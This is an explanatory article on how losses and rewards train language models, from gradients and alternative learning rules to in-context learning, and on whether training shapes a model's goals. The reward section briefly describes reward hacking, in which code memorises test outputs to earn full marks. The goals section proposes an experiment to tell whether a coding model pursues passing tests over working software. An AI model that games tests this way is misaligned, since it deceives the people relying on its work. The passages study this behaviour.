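# What "reward" means in supervised and self-supervised training, and whether training on a loss shapes a model's goals

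## What are a loss and a reward?

A loss and a reward are numbers used to train a neural network, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A loss measures how far the network's output is from an existing target, and training reduces it. A reward scores an output the network produced, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In supervised training, a person or another outside source supplies the target. In self-supervised training, the target comes from the data. For example, the network may predict each next word in a sentence, and the target is the word that actually appears there. Both kinds of training use a loss, but neither uses a reward in the technical sense.

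People still often call the loss a reward, by analogy, because both numbers guide how training changes a model. Manning's *How does GPT Learn?*, a publisher's overview of a book chapter on language models, uses the term "loss/reward function" and describes GPT as receiving reward when its output resembles its training data. This does little harm in a first explanation, but it does more when someone asks what a trained model wants. "Reward" also suggests something its recipient wants, so readers can easily go from "the program computed this number" to "the model wants this number". Whether training on a number shapes a model's goals is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what the numbers are and which program handles them.

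### Weights, activations and tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words, punctuation marks and spaces. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the results of the layer below. The arithmetic uses weights, the stored numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The temporary numbers the network computes while processing an input are called activations. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary that it comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over tens of thousands of other tokens.

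To write a reply, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the forward pass again. The weights stay the same throughout this loop, as *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) emphasises, and ordinary use of a model never changes them. *Controllable AI* puts the number of weights in modern models at between a billion and a trillion. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports 552 billion weights in the main network of its model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, about 16 billion of which are used to produce any one token.

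Training starts from random weights, which a separate program adjusts. The program runs the model on a small batch of data, computes a number, uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would improve that number, makes the changes and moves on to the next batch. This requires a number that responds to small changes in the weights. Accuracy, the share of answers the model gets right, is unsuitable because a tiny change to one weight usually doesn't change which answers are right. Manning gives this as the reason developers train on a smoother substitute.

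### The loss

The usual stand-in is cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. For example, a program might train a network to recognise animals in photographs. If a person has labelled a photograph "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the program computes the loss from that 0.5. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a label as a knowledgeable external supervisor's specification of the correct action for a situation.

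Training on text needs no such supervisor, because each token in a document is the right answer to what follows the tokens before it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how to build language models, gives the example of a passage of five tokens. The program shifts the passage by one place to get four inputs, each with its own target. The targets go to the loss function, which computes the loss, and are not given to the model as separate answers. When the model predicts the fourth token, its forward pass can use only the first three.

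For a stretch of text the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $x_i$ is the actual token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. The term $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to the actual token, given the earlier ones. The symbol $\sum$ adds up the natural logarithms of these probabilities over the $N$ positions that the program counts, and dividing by $N$ gives their average. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the minus sign makes the result a positive number that shrinks as the predictions improve.

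Raschka calculates that a probability of 0.5 for the real token adds about 0.693 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.605. A probability of 1 adds nothing. A passage with just the first two positions would have a loss of about 2.65, the average of the two values, and most of it would come from the token the model gave a probability of 0.01.

The formula uses only the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. If a web page reads "The capital of France is Lyon", the loss on that page falls as the model gives more probability to "Lyon", even though the sentence is false. The text already exists, and the program looks up the probability the model gave to each token in it, so at this stage the model writes nothing for a grader to judge.

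### The stages of training

Developers train current language models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, which uses the next-token loss on an enormous, varied body of text. DeepSeek pretrained its model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for Claude Opus 5. The resulting base model is fluent and contains a great deal of knowledge, and developers then fit it to a particular job in post-training. Anthropic (2026) says that post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5 aimed to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

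Between the two, according to Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, frontier models now go through a further stage called midtraining, about which developers have published little. A model with an unusually complete public record is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and code for every stage of it. The version that reasons in writing before it answers, Olmo 3 Think, went through the following:

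| Stage | Data | What the program compares or scores | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and other documents | The model's prediction against the next token | Loss |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering | The same | Loss |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, with many long documents | The same | Loss |
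| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with finished answers, including long written-out reasoning | The model's prediction against each token of the answer | Loss |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | The model's probabilities for the two given answers | Loss |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts | Answers that the model itself writes | Reward |

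Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss formula on different data. Each example is a prompt and an answer written by a person or another model, and normally only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retraced the later training of the smaller and older OLMo 2, lists this setting as "cross-entropy on assistant tokens". Amo Alonso and Pavone think SFT adds little raw ability and mostly shapes whether a model follows instructions, what format it answers in, and what character it adopts.

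Preference tuning also uses a loss, though it looks more like rewarding because it distinguishes better answers from worse ones. In Olmo 3, other models wrote both answers before training began. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model would reason better. The loss compares the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two answers, and that model writes nothing itself.

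### The reward

For many tasks nobody can supply the right sequence of tokens, though checking an attempt is easy. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and there are countless ways to write one that passes. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model therefore produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the scores set the weight changes. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward:

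$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and $x \sim D$ means that the program draws it from a collection of prompts $D$. $y$ is a complete answer, and $y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the model with weights $\theta$ generated it by sampling each token from its own probabilities. $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the number that the grader returns for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the prompts and all the answers that the model might give. Suppose the grader returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and the model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten. Its expected reward on that problem is 0.3, and training is meant to raise it.

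The important difference between the two formulas is where the text comes from. The text is fixed in the formula for the loss, so the weights affect only its probability, whereas in the formula for the reward they also determine which answers there are to score. With some algebra, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) still write SFT as a special case of RL in *On the Generalization of SFT*, though they call the result a "theoretical lens". Whether the number should go down or up is only a convention about signs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the pretraining objective without the minus sign, as something to maximise, and this changes nothing about pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues even use the word "loss" in their RL stage, for the quantity their program computes from the scores.

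The grader can be almost anything that returns a number. In Olmo 3, the grader for mathematics is a short program that compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. The grader for open-ended conversation is another language model, which gives the reply a score between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues describe a common alternative called a reward model, a separate network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can score new answers in place of people.

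The number then goes to another program, which Ettinger and colleagues call the learner. The learner changes the weights, while a pool of other machines runs the model to produce answers. It takes several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average score from each answer's score. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If all the answers in a group received the same score, whether they were all perfect or all wrong, the differences are zero and the learner discards the group, so the group doesn't change the weights. The scale of the number is also a setting, and in the OLMo 2 run of *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* the reward was ten times the grader's score.

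In the scheme that Yang and colleagues set out, the model chooses each token based on the prompt and the tokens written so far. The score for the finished answer is not part of that input. Textbook diagrams make it sound as if the model received something, because they show the reward arriving at an "agent".

### Three meanings of "reward"

The word "reward" comes from the study of animals, where it refers to much more than a number. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a neuroscience review from 2013, uses it for the substances in food and drink that an animal needs, which support learning, approach behavior, decisions and emotions such as pleasure. A later review, *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (2024), attributes some historical confusion to the word's popularity and distinguishes pleasure, learning and motivation, which are connected but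 can occur separately. Machine learning adopted the word with most of its associations. In one paragraph, Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* says the reward signal defines the agent's goal, compares it to pleasure and pain, and describes it as the main basis for changing how the agent acts.

The coding tasks in Olmo 3 show why these meanings need to be separated. As **a signal that updates weights**, the reward is the number a program returns after running the model's code against a set of tests. That number affects the weights whether or not it was a good choice of reward.

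As **a statement of what the designers want**, the reward stands for something like "write code that works". The number used as the reward can differ from that aim. Ettinger and colleagues tried two scoring rules for it. One gave the share of tests passed, and the other gave 1 for passing them all and 0 otherwise. Code that passes half its tests earns 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second, though the designers want the same thing in both cases. Code that merely stores the tests' expected outputs would earn full marks under either rule, which nobody wanted. Sutton and Barto make the same point about chess in a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. If the designer gives reward for capturing pieces, the program may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They advise giving reward only for what one really wants achieved.

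If a reward is **something an agent enjoys or pursues**, then what counts as a reward would be a fact about the trained model, which neither the scoring rule nor the designers' intentions can establish. The textbook framework includes pursuit by definition, because its "reward hypothesis" treats all goals and purposes as maximising a running total of reward. This assumption is useful for deriving training methods, but it is not an observation about any particular network. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that agents trained by deep RL will come to value their reward primarily and for its own sake. Enjoyment and pursuit also differ from each other, as neuroscientists' separation of pleasure from motivation suggests. Claims about a model's goals concern pursuit, and only pursuit shows up directly in behaviour.

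The same three-way distinction applies to the loss. The number that pretraining lowers is distinct from the capable model its developers hope for, and both are distinct from what the model pursues, if it pursues anything.

### What counts as a goal

Testing such claims requires a definition of "goal" that does not depend on knowing what a model feels. A workable definition is an outcome that a model's behaviour keeps tending towards when circumstances change and reaching it requires different behaviour.

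The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes William James's illustration of the idea. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet and Romeo moves straight towards Juliet, and the two movements look alike until something blocks the way. If a card is placed in front of the magnet, the filings press against it and stay there, but if a wall is placed in front of Romeo, he climbs it or finds a way round.

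Biologists and philosophers of biology use similar criteria. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) describes a goal as a stable end state that a system maintains by correcting for disturbances, and *Mind Everywhere* (2026) lists persistence despite difficulties and having several ways to reach the same end. Some writers require more than this to call something a goal, but the behavioural definition is enough to design an experiment.

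Suppose a coding model always runs the tests before it hands in its work. That habit fits a goal of producing software that works, a goal of passing tests, or no goal beyond repeating a routine common in its training data. An experimenter can distinguish these by planting an error that the tests miss and mentioning it in the project's notes. A model that tends towards working software will fix the error, while one that tends towards passing tests will leave it alone. If the usual test commands stop working, the model that tends towards passing tests will find another way to pass, but a model with only the routine will keep issuing the same commands.

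## Why do the weights need a signal to change?

A weight is a stored number that a program can easily change. The hard part of training is choosing the changes. In a model with a billion weights, each weight could go up or down, and almost none of the possible combinations of changes would improve the model. Training programs choose by computing a gradient, usually with an algorithm called backpropagation. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly.

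### One wrong prediction, worked through

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. Its forward pass ends with one number for each token, called a logit, and these logits are 2, 1 and 0. To get probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. The powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

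The next token in the text is C. The model gave it a probability of 0.090, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, about 2.41.

The program now needs to know how the loss depends on each logit. For cross-entropy the calculus reduces to a subtraction:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, $p_j$ is its probability, and $y_j$ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for the others. A positive result means that raising the logit would raise the loss, so the logit should go down. A step of size 1 subtracts each gradient from its logit:

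| Token | Logit | Probability | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.452 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.253 |
| C (the actual next token) | 0 | 0.090 | −0.910 | 0.910 | 0.295 |

The loss falls to about 1.22. B becomes slightly more probable even though its logit went down, because A's went down much further. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a fall of 1.33 for this step, but the actual fall is 1.19. They differ because the gradient is the slope at the starting point and the slope changes along the way, which is why real training takes small steps.

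In a real model, the program can't adjust the logits directly, because the forward pass recomputes them each time, so it has to adjust the weights that produce them. Each logit is a sum of activations from the layer below, each multiplied by a weight. Say one of those activations is 0.5, and the weights connecting it to the logits for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The gradient for each weight is the gradient at its logit times the activation, or about 0.333, 0.122 and −0.455.

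The activation itself also contributed to the error. The program finds its share by multiplying each logit's gradient by the connecting weight and adding up: 0.4 × 0.665 + 0.1 × 0.245 + (−0.2) × (−0.910), or about 0.47. A slightly lower activation would therefore have given a lower loss. That activation came from weights one layer further down, so the program repeats the two calculations there, with an extra factor for any curved function the layer applies, and carries on down to the first layer. When it has a gradient for every weight, it updates them all at once:

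$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

$\nabla L$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this step is called gradient descent. In practice, the program averages the gradient over all the tokens in a batch and often uses a refinement called Adam, which also uses earlier gradients. According to Manning, Adam needs roughly three times as much memory as the plain method.

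The value 2.41 plays no part in the update. If a programmer added 100 to the loss formula, every gradient would stay the same and so would every weight change, because the program uses only how the loss would respond to each weight. (Under a reward, the program would start from a token the model had picked and scale similar arithmetic by that token's score.)

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, a review of how brains might solve this problem, give the example of a tennis player whose coach marks each serve out of ten. A single mark makes it hard to tell what to change. Over many serves, though, the player can work out which aspects of the serve go with good marks, such as hitting the ball harder or keeping the head higher, and so get separate feedback on each. A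 loss starts out like the single mark, but backpropagation can turn it into feedback on every weight because the program has the whole calculation that led to the loss.

Without that calculation, a program could nudge one weight at a time and run the model again to see whether the loss fell. For a billion weights, this takes about a billion forward passes per step. Changing all the weights at random is faster, but Raman and O'Leary show that in a partly trained network, random changes make performance worse on average. A better rule is to keep the random change if the loss fell and reverse it if not. This works, but the average match between such a step and the direction of steepest descent is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. For a billion weights, it is about 0.000025, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

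The backward calculation doesn't have to be exact. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through random numbers instead of the real weights, and networks with several layers still learned. In the example, this would replace 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 with random values when computing the activation's share. The forward weights gradually adapt until the inaccurate feedback is useful. But the method does poorly on harder problems. It reached roughly a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning methods. The method still needs an error to send back, and computing one requires a target.

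### Hebbian rules

Hebbian rules, which come from neuroscience, use no error at all. In the simplest one a weight changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends, so connections between units that are active together get stronger:

$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto x_i \, x_j$$

In the three-token example, with the logits as the output activities, Hebb's rule would strengthen the connection to A most (0.5 × 2), the connection to B half as much, and the connection to C not at all. The model would become more confident in its wrong answer. Backpropagation also multiplies two numbers to get each weight's change, as *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* points out, but it uses the error at the connection's output end instead of the activity.

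Hebbian rules can pick up regularities in the input. One variant depends on the timing of spikes, the brief pulses that neurons send. If the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, the connection gets stronger, and the reverse order weakens it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* describes a network by Diehl and Cook that used this rule, along with competition between neurons, and reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits. *Building Supervision into Hebbian Plasticity through Spike Agreement* (2026) got much worse results from a spike-timing rule without reward, with accuracy between about 10% (near chance) and 49% across three image collections. It attributes this to the fact that spike timing carries no reference to the correct class. I think the two results are compatible, because the groups a network finds may or may not match the ones people care about.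 Either way, people have to supply the label "seven" for a certain shape.

Researchers add that information in several ways. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) reviews some supervised versions that replace the receiving neuron's activity with a value taken from the label. The method in *Building Supervision into Hebbian Plasticity* compares each hidden neuron's spikes with those of the output neuron for the correct class, and its networks learn to classify without a reward. "Three-factor" rules multiply the Hebbian change by a signal broadcast to the whole network, which can carry a reward. All of these methods need information that depends on the right answer, but only three-factor rules need a score.

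### A separate loss for each layer

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Adamson, 2025) tests a version on handwritten digits in which the program writes a label into the border of each image, using the correct label in one pass and a wrong one in the other. Each layer has its own objective, called goodness, which is the sum of its squared activations. Training raises goodness above a threshold for correctly labelled images and lowers it for the others. Each layer's weights still follow a gradient, but it comes from that layer's own objective instead of an error passed back from the output. Adamson trained networks of 2 to 32 layers and found that deeper layers improved later than shallow ones. A deep layer depends on the features below it and cannot influence them under this algorithm.

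For language models, the nearest equivalent is to cut the network into blocks and train each one to predict the next token by itself. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this raises the loss. A model with 125 million weights reached a loss of 2.771 with ordinary backpropagation. With the simplest local design, splitting it into two blocks added 0.046 to the loss, and four blocks added 0.132. The later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions. Each block had learned to predict tokens without preparing anything useful for the blocks above. Training the first block to predict the token after next as well helped, but giving deeper blocks the same task made the results worse.

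*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes down some of the missing information by having each block make its predictions through a copy of the final block's output weights, taken from the previous training step. A model with two billion weights, trained on 15 billion tokens of text, averaged 45.8% on six standard tests when split into two blocks and 45.3% when split into four, against 46.1% with backpropagation through the whole model. Earlier attempts came much less close. *SOLO* appeared a month after *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concluded that no alternative matched backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. But each block contains six or twelve layers and the program still backpropagates within it, so the result is not a clear counterexample.

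Another way to do without the incoming gradient is to have each layer predict it. *Model of Models* (2026) reports that this worked for a small two-layer network but collapsed beyond a few layers unless every stage also had a local loss. With the local losses in place, removing the gradient predictors did no harm.

### Scores without backpropagation

Evolution strategies need only a score for the whole model, so they work even when nobody can differentiate the calculation that produced it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune every weight of models with up to 8 billion weights. Their program makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each, has each copy answer the training problems and scores the answers. It then updates the original:

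$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n \, \varepsilon_n$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise added to copy $n$, $Z_n$ is that copy's score relative to the others, $N$ is the number of copies, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update raises a weight if the copies in which the noise raised it tended to score well.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights rose from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement learning run in Qiu and colleagues' comparison reached 32.5%.

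This is surprising in light of Raman and O'Leary's calculation, since 30 random directions are a tiny sample of the billions available. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives an explanation from earlier work, that a pretrained model can learn a new task by moving along comparatively few directions. By then, backpropagation has already done most of the training. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) needed far more copies when they used evolution strategies to pretrain a small language model from scratch. With 1,048,576 copies, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a model of similar size that they trained with backpropagation. The evolution strategies run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison is also between two different architectures, and the backpropagation run didn't use refinements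 like Adam.

Evolution strategies may also make a model forget some of what it already knows. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for concentrating on one dataset and not analysing how the model degraded during training. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* describes significant forgetting compared with a common reinforcement learning method, in models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights. It proposes that this happens because evolution strategies make larger changes, spread over more of the weights. Such changes are roughly what one would expect when credit is assigned using noise, since weights with no bearing on the task change too.

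### Changes that skip the loss

Weight decay, a routine part of training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step without using any data, target or score. On its own, it teaches the network nothing. A thousand steps at 0.1% each would leave every weight at about 37% of its original size, regardless of its role in the network. But according to *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (2025), once a network settles down, updates from the learning signal must enlarge the weights on average to balance this shrinking, and those updates resemble Hebb's rule. Weight changes that look Hebbian can therefore come from ordinary training on a loss.

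Model merging adds together the results of separate training runs. In the simplest version a developer fine-tunes copies of one model on different tasks, subtracts the original weights from each copy, and adds the differences back to the original:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{T} (\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

The differences in this formula came from minimising a loss, though the formula itself contains none. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) proves that after a single pass of gradient descent over the full dataset, each difference is exactly the negative gradient of that task's loss times the learning rate. Adding the differences is then the same as taking one step on all the tasks' losses together. With more passes, the match is only approximate. Developers also use a score to choose the scaling factor $\lambda$, by testing merged models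 on held-out data, as *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026) describes.

A person can also edit weights directly. Setting a weight to zero requires no loss, but an edit that makes a model give a specific new answer to a question has to be based on that answer. Editing methods typically use the answer as a target and solve for a weight change that makes it likely.

Finally, one network, called a hypernetwork, can output weight changes for another. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a hypernetwork reads a document and produces a small set of additional weights in one forward pass. With these loaded, a second model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. This process doesn't compute a loss, but the hypernetwork first had to learn it from a large collection of documents, questions and answers. When a similar system in *Parametric Skills* (2026) is trained, gradients from the loss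 pass through the generated weights into the hypernetwork, while the second model's own weights stay fixed.

### How general is the need?

Weights can change without any signal, as they do under decay and Hebb's rule. But for the changes to improve performance on a particular task, they have to be related somehow to what counts as better. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* applies this to brains, treating it as true by definition that if an animal has learned a task, its neurons must have changed in a direction that reduces error.

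Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, turn this into a theorem. Take any learning rule that makes small changes and improves some numerical measure of performance over time. Under fairly mild conditions its updates $g$ have the form

$$g = -M^{-1} \, \nabla L$$

where $L$ is a loss and $M$ is a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. With two or more weights, many different steps lead downhill, and each one is the steepest if distances are measured in a suitable way. In the three-token example, suppose a rule raises C's logit by 0.5 and leaves the other two alone. This isn't the gradient step, but the loss still falls, from 2.41 to 1.96, and some $M$ turns one step into the other.

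The theorem applies only to rules that already improve the measure, and the loss can be something an observer writes down afterwards. Nothing inside the learner has to compute $L$ or $M$, so the result gives no reason to think that a brain or a trained network contains its loss in any form. The theorem does rule out steady improvement at a task through changes unrelated to that task.

Sending one loss back through an entire network is a much more specific requirement of current practice. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* attributes part of this method's dominance to hardware, because developers use chips built for the large matrix multiplications it consists of. SOLO and the evolution strategies experiments show that language models can learn without it, though with somewhat lower quality or more computing time. Both still train on a number that someone chose, which for pretraining is still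 next-token loss.

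## How does training on data differ from reading it?

A user can type "The capital of France is Lyon" into a prompt, or a developer can put the same sentence in a model's training data. In the prompt, the sentence changes only the model's activations. The model may answer "Lyon" later in that conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same model as before. In training, the sentence makes "Lyon" slightly more probable in every later conversation about the capital of France, even if the sentence doesn't appear in it.

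People describe both as exposing a model to data, but only training leaves anything behind in the weights.

### What text in a prompt can change

A prompt can change a model's activations a great deal. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid, then made a list by moving repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour. They gave only this list to Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B and examined its representation of each word, the pattern of activations that carries information about that word. As the list got longer, the representations of words that were neighbours on the grid moved closer together, and eventually a plot of all the representations looked like the grid. Shortly afterwards, the model got much better at predicting which words could come next. Copying neighbours from earlier in the list could not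 explain how its accuracy rose.

Associations from pretraining remained alongside the new ones. When Park and colleagues arranged words in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides by a late layer, matching their positions in the ring. When they scrambled the days of the week, the usual order remained the strongest pattern in the activations, and the scrambled order was a weaker one. With enough context, the model still predicted correctly from the scrambled order.

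Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) tested a model on walks that mixed two graphs and found both graphs in its activations at once. They concluded that the model infers the graph structure and copies recent steps through two mechanisms working in parallel.

A representation like this may be of little use for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues reproduced the grid effect in four open models, then tested them on tasks that depended on it. The models reliably continued the walk when it ran straight into their reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the reply, although the grid was just as clear in their activations. In a harder test, the models had to work out a rule such as "move two squares down" from examples.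 They got about 40% right on the smaller grid. Some got more than 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates.

Ordinary conversation can also reorganise a model's representations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a property off the model's activations, to tell true answers from false ones. Then they replayed a written conversation in which the model discusses its own consciousness, and applied the probe at each turn. The probe kept working on basic science questions. But on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, its results reversed, and it classified answers as true that it had classified as false at the start.

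The model's answers changed too. After a conversation in which it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and its underlying knowledge had not changed. When they gave it a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, its representations switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction that the prompt clearly presented as a story had much less effect. These results fit the role-play explanation well, but the researchers tested few conversations and did not show that these representations cause the model's answers. Whether or not the model was playing a role, the change is in the activations, and a fresh conversation starts without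 it.

### Is in-context learning a hidden weight update?

Some researchers describe in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt, as a kind of training. In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer (the network design behind current language models) can learn to process examples in its prompt in a way that matches gradient descent. Their tasks were small regression problems, where the network must infer a linear formula from pairs of numbers.

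Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove something more general. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small ordinary network then processes the result. Suppose that for some token attention outputs 2 without the context and 4 with it, and that the next weight is 3. With the context, the result is 3 × 4 = 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 would also give 12, because 6 × 2 = 12. The context has therefore had the same effect as raising the weight from 3 to 6. For lists of numbers, the smallest equivalent change is

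$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

where $W$ is the table of weights that follows attention, $a$ is attention's output without the context, and $\delta a$ is how much the context changes it. In the example this gives (3 × 2) × 2 / 4 = 3.

The weight stays at 3. The computer multiplies it by 4, and the weight of 6 appears only in an equivalent calculation that nobody runs. The equivalent weight depends on which token the model is processing. If the same context moves attention's output for another token from 1 to 1.5, the equivalent weight is 4.5, so in general no single new set of weights reproduces the context's effect exactly.

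The link to gradient descent is also looser than it sounds. Dherin and colleagues write the changes from successive tokens as gradient steps, but they point out that any series of changes can take that form with a suitable choice of loss. The result holds even for an untrained network with random weights. They do recover an ordinary regression loss for a simplified form of attention, but with hand-picked weights. They also found some experimental support in a transformer trained on linear functions, where the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning on the same examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves models trained on language to future work.

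Some assistants seem to remember earlier conversations because software saves notes in a memory file and puts them into later prompts. These notes work like any other text in a prompt, and deleting the file removes their effect. Continual learning, in the stricter sense of further training as new data arrives, does change the weights. Researchers can also turn a context into a lasting weight change. Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed "thought patch" to a context's effects on many queries in a one-layer network, and the hypernetworks described earlier produce weight changes from documents.

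### How training builds representations

A model's representations form during pretraining because they help lower the loss, though pretraining never specifies which ones the model should have. The clearest demonstration uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A record of a game lists only the squares played.

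Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million such lists, made of random legal moves, with the usual next-token loss. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. They then repeated the training without the games that start with one particular opening move out of the four possible. The error rate on games from the full set was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised the games.

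The legal moves depend on the whole board, so an internal representation of the board would help the network predict them. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Their best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its original predictions were applied to the same boards. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

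These probes were small networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that such a probe computes the board from the moves on its own. A linear probe has much less capacity to do so. Linear probes failed at first, but they succeeded in later work when researchers labelled discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white (*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, 2026). Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found similar board features in all of them.

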